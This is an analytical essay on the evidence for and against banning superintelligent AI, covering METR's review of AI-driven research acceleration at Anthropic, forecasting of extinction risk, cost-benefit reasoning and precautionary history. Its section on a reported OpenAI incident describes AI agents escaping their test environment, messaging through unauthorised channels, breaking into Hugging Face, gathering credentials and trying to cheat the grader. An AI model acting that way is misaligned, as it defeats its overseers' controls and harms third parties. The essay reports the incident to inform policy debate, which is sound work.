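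In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) also judged that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and to the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. It thought the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

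Almost everyone in the debate accepts some evaluations. The tests behind San Francisco's ban on facial recognition exposed failures, and rights and reliability critics accept such failures as grounds for restriction. Catastrophic-risk advocates look for tests that a model passes too well. Reliability critics distrust those results because a model with excellent scores may still fail at ordinary work. Catastrophic-risk advocates who follow Cohen's argument discount reassuring results from very capable agents.

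### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of roughly 2.5 full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

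Their estimate that the pace had doubled, which Schlangen cited, uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline. They would not have been surprised by a true multiple nearer 1.3 or 3. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The table compares the index's growth since October 2025 with its earlier growth.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
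|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's models, 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across alternative methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The main estimate implies that Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. METR got a lower figure when it included all developers, and suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI's help.

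A faster pace of research is not itself a harm, so advocates who cite it as grounds for a ban need a further premise, such as that automated research will produce a dangerous system before anyone has learned to control it. The Sanders–Casar bill assumes this in its clause on precursors.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

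In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who fears catastrophe, drew a much darker conclusion from the assessment. Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away and that such speed would be "likely to cause everyone to die". METR's measurements support the claim about pace, within wide margins, but the claim that everyone would likely die depends on the theoretical arguments.

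### Evidence the public cannot see

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

The difference between public and private evidence can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true effect exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from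 one indicator in the private version. The public wording was defensible, but it concealed how close the estimate was to the limit.

Members of the British Parliament asked for the missing evidence. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, called them serious, and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, replied the same day that MPs need evidence to judge the risks to the country, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026).

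Secrecy weakens the public justification for a ban even if METR is right. A company that a ban would put out of business could not examine the best evidence for the ban, and a voter would have to trust an organisation that sees the evidence only with Anthropic's permission. The problem is worse because METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have found it more or less worrying.

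Giving Byrne's committee a confidential copy would help, since legislators could then check the reasoning before voting. The public still could not check it, but governments already ask for similar trust when they act on secret intelligence. The public part of the assessment can still support a modest measure, such as a duty to report the pace of automated research. It is a poor basis for a permanent ban, which requires much more trust in the part that outsiders cannot read.

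Anthropic's reason for secrecy is also partly about safety, if publication would help less careful developers move faster. Byrne suspects that companies are putting competition before public safety. The same redaction may serve both safety and a company's competitive interests, and outsiders cannot tell how much it serves each without reading the redacted text.

Terms of access matter for favourable reviews too. In their October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed it entirely. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if companies can veto reviews, the published ones may not be typical of all those that evaluators write.

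### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. By OpenAI's account, agents that ran mainly on an unreleased research model escaped their isolated test environment. They exchanged messages through unauthorised channels, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mostly trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers.

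Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and was still assessing whether the intruders had reached partners' or customers' data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in the next day and disclosed its part on 21 July.

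The break-in was a documented harm, though a fairly small one. An identifiable company suffered an intrusion into its private systems, and both companies have published accounts of it. Perset and Aranda's list for the OECD includes harm to property, and the law protects a company's computers and data much as it protects an individual's. Neither company reported any physical injuries.

As a documented harm, the event supports stricter security in laboratories, a duty to report such incidents, and compensation for the victim. A company having to replace its passwords would be a weak reason to forbid superintelligence, so supporters of a capability ban treat the event as a *warning incident*, in which an AI system did something dangerous without causing the much larger harm that they fear. The same event can be both a documented harm and a warning incident.

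OpenAI itself calls the event a "warning shot", evidence that without proper safeguards capable agents can get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. Lawmakers quickly cited it as evidence too, though not always for a ban. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran named it as an example when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Their bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems.

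The incident supports only part of the theoretical argument about long-term planning agents. Cohen and his co-authors had warned that a test is dangerous if it gives an agent a real chance to escape, and OpenAI unintentionally gave its agents such a chance. Some agents reasoned about how to satisfy the program that graded them, which resembles the reward-seeking predicted in the argument. Others stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

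But under the argument, a sufficiently capable agent will also behave well until it can safely misbehave, and these agents misbehaved during a test and left a record that OpenAI could study. Some refused to take part, and one called the group's activity "clearly unethical". The intrusion also ended when people intervened. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, two days after the agents entered its production systems. The event is therefore good evidence that current agents can escape a particular enclosure, but much weaker evidence that a future system could resist everyone who tried to stop it.

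Sceptics and advocates also disagree about the cause. OpenAI's findings give some support to Cal Newport's complaint about "reckless experiments". An internal team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know what this activity meant. The company had not applied its monitoring of agents' reasoning to these tests. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

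The test also encouraged the agents to persist. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident were among those 198.

Advocates can answer that OpenAI had tested the enclosure and its agents still escaped by combining flaws nobody had known about. Both explanations are probably right. Better precautions would have stopped these agents, but the company did not know which precautions it needed until the existing ones failed.

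Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the break-in but not the warning signs in May. In August, Representative Casar and dozens of colleagues asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent security lapses. According to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), both companies' answers fell short of that request.

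People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about a ban, because the effect of new evidence depends on what someone believed before. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the incident if the fear is right ÷ chance of the incident if it is wrong)

Suppose a break-in like this is twice as likely if advanced AI will eventually escape control permanently as it is if engineers will manage to correct such faults. Someone who thought permanent loss of control had a 1% chance should then raise that estimate to about 2%, and someone who started at 30% should raise it to about 46%. The ratio of two is invented, and no investigation of a single incident could measure it. If the incident was about equally likely either way, it should hardly change anyone's estimate, however alarming it was.

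### Forecasts of extinction

Some advocates try to put a number on the danger. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events such as elections and wars, spent months estimating risks and trying to persuade one another. These were their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

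| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

These figures are dated, since they precede the models and incidents of the past four years, but the disagreement is still instructive. The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', and few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to fundamental differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

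Narayanan and Kapoor consider this the best exercise of its kind but still think governments should not use the results. In a world of eight billion people, even the superforecasters' median implies about 30 million expected deaths, which would justify drastic measures if the estimate were reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a good reason to think it is, because a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways.

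One way to estimate the risk of a harm that has not happened is to count similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers, who form what statisticians call a *reference class*. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and fatal accidents as reference classes for extinction by AI. None of these provides much evidence about whether developers will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

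Another way to estimate the probability of a harm that has not happened is to calculate it from a well-tested theory, as scientists do for asteroid impacts. The forecasters in the tournament had no such theory, and many of their written explanations were speculation about what a powerful AI might want.

A forecaster who has no cases or theory to support a prediction can still ask people to trust a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that success in predicting elections does not show that someone can predict extinction, and that even a very long record might not reveal that a forecaster exaggerates rare risks.

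Both know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true figure. G does the same except that G never goes below 1%, so a one-in-a-million risk becomes one in a hundred. F is plainly the better forecaster, and the puzzle is how many forecasts it would take for the scores to show it. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability that he or she gave to what actually happened. The calculation runs roughly as follows:

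1. F and G differ only on events whose true probability is below 1%, which make up 1% of the total.
2. On those events, G's average score is worse by at most about 0.01.
3. Averaged over all events, the gap is therefore at most 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.
4. Luck also affects the scores. With N forecasts each, it typically moves the difference between the two averages by about √(0.1 ÷ N).
5. After a million forecasts, luck still accounts for about 0.0003, which hides the gap. After 100 million it accounts for about 0.00003, and the gap begins to show.

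So it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident of seeing F outscore G. With the Brier score, another common rule, it would take about a trillion.

The example makes detection harder than necessary because F and G forecast different events, so luck affects their scores separately. If they answered the same questions, they would receive identical scores on the 99% where they agree, and most of the luck would cancel out. Roughly 100,000 questions would then be enough, including about 1,000 on events with a probability below 1%. A researcher who asked only about such rare events could detect G's exaggeration with about 1,000 questions. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call such exaggeration "empirically undetectable".

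Their objection still stands in a narrower form. Nobody can assemble a thousand settled questions that resemble extinction by AI, so a good record on floods or coups would be little evidence of accuracy about extinction. The forecasts are weak mainly because they lack a reference class, and the hundred million weakens them less than it appears to.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule infinitely penalizes a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then occurs, but only slightly penalizes one who overstates a rare risk, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to overestimate. These biases are possible, but nobody can measure their size without a reliable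 estimate for comparison.

### Replies to the critics

Defenders of forecasting answer that people who refuse to give a number still make predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and a listener may take "negligible" to mean one in a hundred or one in a billion. Giving a number makes such differences visible, but it does not prevent every misunderstanding. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, bewildered many experts by regarding a 15% chance of catastrophe as optimistic.

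Forecasts can also record how opinion changes as evidence arrives. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021 and 45% by late January. It reached 70% on 11 February, when some commentators were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This was a success, but the forecasters had troop movements to follow and earlier wars for comparison, and they learned within weeks whether they were right.

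A more promising approach is to ask forecasters in advance which events would change their estimates. One who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and another who puts it at one in a million might agree that an AI-enabled attack on a national power grid would worry them more. They could then watch for such attacks without settling their original disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasts of AI milestones, provided that the outcome is clear and matters in practice.

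The hardest objection for Narayanan and Kapoor to answer is that uncertainty about the risk also applies to their own claims. They claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and a reader commenting on their essay asks how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. If the forecasts are worthless, governments can't know whether the danger is high or low. The reader adds that a sensible policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

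Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom, which is a reasonable principle of government. This principle can justify refusing a ban when the evidence is weak, but it does not reduce the danger. Their claim about the effect of restrictions needs independent support. They tried to supply it in 2026 with their argument for resilience.

Another reader points out a difficulty for both sides, which is that a legislator needs to know how much a ban would reduce the chance of catastrophe, and a single estimate of extinction risk does not show this. With asteroids, scientists can estimate the danger if people do nothing and compare it with the danger after a rescue mission. AI has no natural case of doing nothing, because the companies that build the systems also try to make them controllable. Even a perfect forecast of extinction would not show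 whether a ban was worth having unless somebody also forecast what would happen with the ban in place.

Advocates of a ban do not have to rely on these numbers. The European Commission's guidelines on precaution, for example, do not require a figure for the probability of harm. Many advocates would rest their argument on how severe and irreversible the disaster would be.

### What each camp accepts

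The table sets out what each camp's usual arguments commit it to accepting as grounds for a ban, though individuals within each camp differ.

| Evidence | Catastrophic-risk advocates | Rights critics | Reliability critics | Opponents of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical argument | Yes, if the disaster would be final | Yes, if a practice is wrong in itself; rarely for loss of control | Rarely, without an established method of risk assessment | No |
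| Capability evaluation | Yes, if it reveals a dangerous ability | Yes, if it reveals bias or a threat to rights | Yes, if it reveals dangerous failures in a particular use | No, but some support more testing |
| Warning incident | Yes, as a sign of worse to come | Mainly for the harm it has already done | More often grounds for safety rules than for a ban | Rarely, if engineers can fix the fault |
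| Forecast of extinction | Some do; others rely on severity alone | Rarely | No | No |

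## Which mistake costs more, banning too early or too late?

People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about a ban because they would rather risk different mistakes. A government that bans something harmless commits a *false positive*. A government that permits something harmful commits a *false negative*. To compare them, a legislator has to estimate how likely each mistake is and how bad its consequences would be.

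### A formula for the comparison

Let p be the probability of disaster without a ban, r the share of that risk the ban would remove, and L the loss if the disaster happened. Let B be the cost of the ban, including the benefits people would give up. On average the ban prevents a loss of p × r × L, so it is worth having if

p × r × L > B

Suppose that L is 10,000 units of human welfare, that the ban would remove a fifth of the risk (r = 0.2), and that it would cost 20 units. These values are invented. Dividing B by r × L gives the probability above which the ban pays:

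20 ÷ (0.2 × 10,000) = 0.01, or 1%

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The ban prevents an expected loss of 60 at 3%, three times its cost, but only 7.6 at 0.38%, which is less than its cost. Two legislators who held these different values of p but agreed on everything else would therefore vote in opposite ways.

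Agreeing on p would not settle the matter either, because the threshold moves with the other values.

| Change to the example | The ban pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The ban removes 60% of the risk | 0.33% |
| The ban removes 2% of the risk | 10% |
| The ban costs 200 | 10% |
| The loss is 100,000 | 0.1% |

A superforecaster who thought the ban would remove 60% of the risk should support it, and an expert who thought it would remove 2% should oppose it, even though the expert is far more worried about AI.

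The share r can also be negative. In *Rules for Robots*, written for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, Broughel argues that a ban could stop well-intentioned companies while rogue states and hackers carried on. Suppose that development moved to these careless builders and the total risk rose by a tenth, so that r = −0.1. The left side of the formula is then negative for any p above zero, so no probability of disaster can justify the ban. The ban also does more harm as p rises, adding 30 units of expected loss if p is 3% and 300 if p is 30%. Persuading the public that AI is extremely dangerous therefore does not answer the objection that a ban would help reckless builders.

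Broughel describes how this could happen but does not estimate how likely it is. A legislator who is unsure of r can use its average value. If there is a 70% chance that the ban removes 30% of the risk and a 30% chance that it adds 20%, the average r is 0.15, and the threshold in the example rises to about 1.3%. An international agreement that other countries obeyed would raise r considerably.

### A ban on a use that already has victims

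The formula is easier to fill in for a use ban such as the EU's ban on nudification. People are already suffering the harm, so p is close to 1 and the test becomes r × L > B. Researchers can estimate L from records, although in the Grok case they had more success counting images than victims. Regulators can estimate r by comparing the amount of abuse before and after the ban, or in countries with and without one. They can estimate B by asking companies what their safeguards cost and checking which lawful uses they block.

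Suppose a type of app harms 5,000 people a year and a ban would prevent 40% of that harm, sparing 2,000 people a year. Legislators could weigh that against what lawful users would lose. If they had overestimated the share of harm prevented, perhaps because people kept running open-weight models at home, they would find out within a few years and could change the law. Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk this way.

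Some critics who argue from rights would reject this calculation. They think the pleasure other people take in an app does not count against a woman's claim not to appear in its images, so B should include only the loss of legitimate uses.

### Very large losses

If L is large enough, the formula can justify almost anything. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should bet on God's existence, because even a small chance of infinite happiness is worth more than any finite sacrifice. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, the same reasoning supports any ban with any chance of preventing it, however great the sacrifice.

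A finite L can have nearly the same effect. If extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, a ban that removed a fifth of a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction would save 2,000 lives on average, although hardly anyone would take such a small risk seriously. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", a name the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky coined in 2007. In a dialogue Nick Bostrom published in 2009, an unarmed mugger talks Pascal out of his wallet by promising an astronomical reward. Broughel accuses some advocates of AI regulation of arguing this way, and warns that a society could bankrupt itself "chasing phantom risks".

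Advocates can reply that their probabilities are not tiny. Homeowners insure against fire even though the chance of one in any year is well below 1%. The argument also works without counting future generations. If L is the 8 billion people now alive, p is the superforecasters' 0.38% and r is 0.2, a ban would save about 6 million lives on average. This is a good reply for anyone who trusts the estimate of p. Narayanan and Kapoor do not, and if a figure of 3% has no better foundation than one in a trillion, the objection still applies.

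Another way to resist the mugger's argument is to ignore every probability below some minimum, such as one in 100,000. Regulators often do something like this, but the minimum is arbitrary, and applying it to each risk separately can miss a serious danger made up of many small ones. A thousand separate risks of one in a million would all be ignored, though together they add up to about one in a thousand.

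A more useful reply is Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle, which is that the precaution might also lead to catastrophe. For example, some people have proposed worldwide surveillance to prevent dangerous AI, and Broughel points out that a global totalitarian state would threaten civilisation too. When both choices could lead to catastrophe, the size of L no longer settles the question, and each side needs evidence that the disaster it fears is more likely.

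Broughel would require empirical proof that the problem exists and that the proposed solution would work. It is fair to ask for proof that the solution would work, but for the reason Bostrom gave, nobody can fully prove the problem exists before a disaster that allows no recovery. Broughel does allow exceptions, accepting strict limits where harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, as with software that would probably make dangerous pathogens easy to produce.

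For other cases, Broughel prefers resilience to prevention, partly because resilience does as well as prevention in four of the eight scenarios in *Rules for Robots* and better in the other four. But in the four where it does better, superintelligent AI is impossible or harmless, or no policy could prevent the harm. The comparison also doesn't account for how likely each scenario is.

### The value of keeping a choice open

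The formula treats a ban as a one-time decision. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why this can be a mistake when one choice is permanent and people expect to learn more. In their example, the owners of a natural area can preserve it now and still develop it later, but they cannot undo development. Preservation therefore has an additional value, now called *option value*, because it lets the owners decide when they know more.

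Suppose a new AI system has a 90% chance of being safe. If it is safe, it brings a gain of 100, and if it is dangerous, it causes a loss of 400. Waiting reduces the gain to 80.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50 |
| Wait, find out whether it is safe, and build only if it is | 0.9 × 80 = 72 |
| Wait, find out nothing, and build anyway | 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 400 = 32 |

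Building now has a positive expected value, but waiting is better if people learn something in the meantime. If they learn nothing, they only lose by waiting. A ban that also stopped safety research would lose most of the option value of waiting. This is a problem for the Sanders–Casar bill, which bans possession of any system with a precursor trait, because researchers may need such systems to learn how to control them.

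People must also be able to use the option in time. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe a 1976 decision of this kind, when American health officials expected a swine flu epidemic. One adviser suggested making a vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign that the disease was spreading. Officials apparently rejected this because distribution would take too long. In the 1957 epidemic, doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began. Opponents of a ban on superintelligence who would rather wait for a clearer sign have to explain why a government could still act in time once that sign came.

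A ban keeps the choice open only if the harm it does while in force can be undone. Legislators can repeal laws, and regulators do reverse their decisions. In 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on saccharin, a sweetener that had caused bladder cancer in rats. It dropped the requirement after scientists concluded that the process that caused the cancer in rats does not occur in people. But repealing a ban does not help a patient who has already died without a treatment it blocked, and a country that lets a rival overtake it during a ban may not regain its lead.

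Restrictions can also last longer than the evidence for them. In 1968 American regulators withdrew permission to kill bacteria in canned bacon by irradiating it, after finding harmful effects in animals that ate irradiated food. They approved no further uses of irradiation until the early 1980s, although scientists had broadly agreed for some time that it was safe. Many shoppers still avoided irradiated food afterwards. A ban on superintelligence is therefore not completely reversible, though it is more reversible than extinction. A permanent ban is harder to reverse than one that expires unless legislators renew it.

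### Warnings that governments ignored

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* is the best-known collection of false negatives, cases in which governments acted too late. All fourteen case studies in the first volume (2001) are of this kind, beginning with reports of radiation injuries in 1896 and the first credible warning about asbestos in 1898. The second volume (2013) adds leaded petrol, mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, and second-hand smoke, among others. In its historical chapters on health, the agency finds that there was more than enough evidence to act much earlier, and that businesses were slow and sometimes obstructive.

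The agency plausibly explains the delays by noting that preventive measures cost identifiable people money soon, while the harm from doing nothing usually comes later, to people who are harder to identify. In the formula's terms, officials see B more clearly than L. This explanation fits asbestos well but AI less well, because banning an AI system can also harm people nobody can identify, such as patients the system would have cured if it had been built.

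These cases cannot show how often early warnings prove correct. The editor chose the topics with advice from colleagues, the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of occupational and environmental health. They were looking for lessons, so they chose hazards that had turned out to be real. To calculate a success rate, researchers would also need to count the warnings that governments ignored and that came to nothing, and people have forgotten most of those.

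### The 88 alleged false alarms

For the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of precaution that had proved unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner then searched the literature and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation. Their analysis first appeared in Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

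They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. They relied on international scientific reviews where they could, then on national reviews, and then on individual studies. Counting the entries in their list gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
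|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists have not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Regulators took no action | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were swine flu, food irradiation, and an official decision in 1971 to plant extra maize because of a crop disease that did less damage than expected. Only the restrictions on irradiation closely resemble a ban. Saccharin stayed on sale with a label, and in the swine flu and maize cases the government encouraged an activity instead of forbidding one.

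Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives". Their study is good evidence that critics of precaution often choose poor examples, since the critics had listed damage to the ozone layer and lung cancer from second-hand smoke as false alarms. It does not support the comparison, because Hansen and Tickner did not count false negatives. Their 88 cases also come from critics' complaints, which leave out any needless rule that no critic wrote about, so 4 out of 88 is not the rate at which precautionary rules prove needless.

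The largest group is the 32 cases without a verdict. If all of them proved harmless and regulators had acted on every one, there would be 36 false positives. Cox (2007) also argues, in *Regulatory False Positives*, that the study called some risks real on weak grounds, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, or statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria could hide even a large number of false positives. Hansen and Tickner admit that the sorting involves judgement, and they published the full list so that others could repeat it.

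Their definition also leaves out cost. A rule that costs billions to remove a real but tiny risk is not a false positive by their test, even though B would be much greater than p × r × L. Counting cases also gives each one equal weight, though one serious mistake could matter more than a dozen minor ones.

Broughel's main example may be such a mistake. Vitamin A deficiency kills and blinds children in poor countries, so scientists engineered golden rice to supply beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Broughel cites some estimates that European rules on genetically modified crops delayed the rice by as much as ten years. The early varieties also contained too little beta-carotene, so regulators did not cause all of the delay. But if they caused even a few years of it, more people may have died than in all four cases that Hansen and Tickner accept. Hansen and Tickner list genetically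 modified organisms as one unsettled case and do not assess golden rice separately.

Critics also cite nuclear power, arguing that the United States stopped ordering reactors out of excessive caution after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and so burned more fossil fuel. Hansen and Tickner answer that orders had already fallen sharply for financial reasons, and that accidents and radioactive waste are real hazards. The earlier fall in orders weakens the claim that precaution stopped the industry. But Hansen and Tickner do not compare the hazards of nuclear power with the illness that coal smoke causes, which a fair judgement would require.

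The American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, is more concerned about how precaution affects industry. According to AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), precaution can distort regulators' priorities, justify protectionism and stifle innovation, and governments should regulate specific applications of language models instead of the technology as a whole. Hansen and Tickner, however, argue that even mistaken precaution can encourage innovation, as when saccharin's troubles created an opportunity for other sweeteners. The saccharin example shows that companies adapted, but not that the public gained more than it lost.

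### Ozone, tobacco and swine flu

The first bans on ozone-depleting chemicals relied on a prediction of damage that no one had yet detected. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Scientists did not report the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica until 1985, so governments had measurements of the damage when they agreed to limit CFCs worldwide in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who write that the prediction "motivated people to check for damage".

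Tobacco harmed people long before it was effectively regulated. Studies published around 1950 linked smoking to lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking was a cause. The next year a cancer doctor told Congress not to act without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped organise its campaign of delay, later wrote, "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

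Green's "always" is too strong, but the tobacco case shows a weakness in any rule that bans must wait for documented harm. Nobody doubted that smokers were dying of lung cancer, but the industry disputed the cause, and it could keep doing so for as long as governments accepted the argument.

Swine flu shows how a prediction can fail. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the influenza of 1918, and one of them died. Scientists had reason to expect an epidemic. Every new strain they knew of had caused a major one, and new strains had tended to appear late in one season and return in force the next. One theory held that major epidemics came every eleven years, and another that dangerous strains returned after sixty or seventy. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, and about 40 million people had received the vaccine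 when officials suspended the programme. The epidemic never came, and by mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that was more common among the vaccinated. Six of those patients had died.

A false positive is not always a bad decision. The programme and the lawsuits that followed cost roughly $224 million, while the epidemic of 1968 had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented half of such a loss, an invented figure, and if one ignores inflation, the programme was worth starting at any probability above

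224 ÷ (0.5 × 3,900) ≈ 0.11, or 11%

Many experts in March 1976 could reasonably have put the chance higher than that, but they were slow to change their minds. In a British experiment, only four of six infected volunteers developed symptoms, all minor. This suggested that the virus was milder than the experts feared, but the programme continued.

The ozone prediction was stronger because it relied on chemical reactions that other scientists could test in a laboratory, whereas the flu theories extrapolated from a handful of past epidemics. With superintelligence, researchers can test whether today's agents seek reward in dangerous ways, but they have to extrapolate from those agents to a system that nobody has built. CFCs were also easier to replace because spray cans worked with other propellants, so B was small. For a ban on superintelligence, B would be similarly small only if narrower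 AI systems could provide most of the same benefits.

### The demand for proof in AI policy

Opponents of AI regulation have asked for more evidence both from people who warn of catastrophic risks and from those who criticize AI on rights grounds. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, though it was not a ban. Representative Zoe Lofgren and several colleagues urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject it, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or dangerous weapons resulting from advanced models.

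Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a California law on AI risks "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and that this one lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. Casper and colleagues cite the veto as an example of a politician demanding too much proof of future risks. Their criticism is only partly fair, because Newsom also wrote that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting.

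The governor's more specific complaint was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. It would also apply strict standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them. In the formula's terms, Newsom was saying that r was too low and B too high, and someone who takes the danger very seriously could agree.

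Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied in a statement on the California State Senate website that leading AI experts had helped write the bill, and he rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis. Newsom promised to look for the missing evidence and, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), asked the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other researchers to help produce the analysis.

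Rights critics face the same demand, although they can point to victims. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a technology policy adviser, who called action against AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem" and said there "hasn't been massive evidence" of it. Helberg had an interest in the debate. He advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military, from 2023 to 2025 and now holds a senior post in the State Department, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group. Smith (2026) points out in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* that the US administration's policy framework of March 2026 leaves out algorithmic discrimination.

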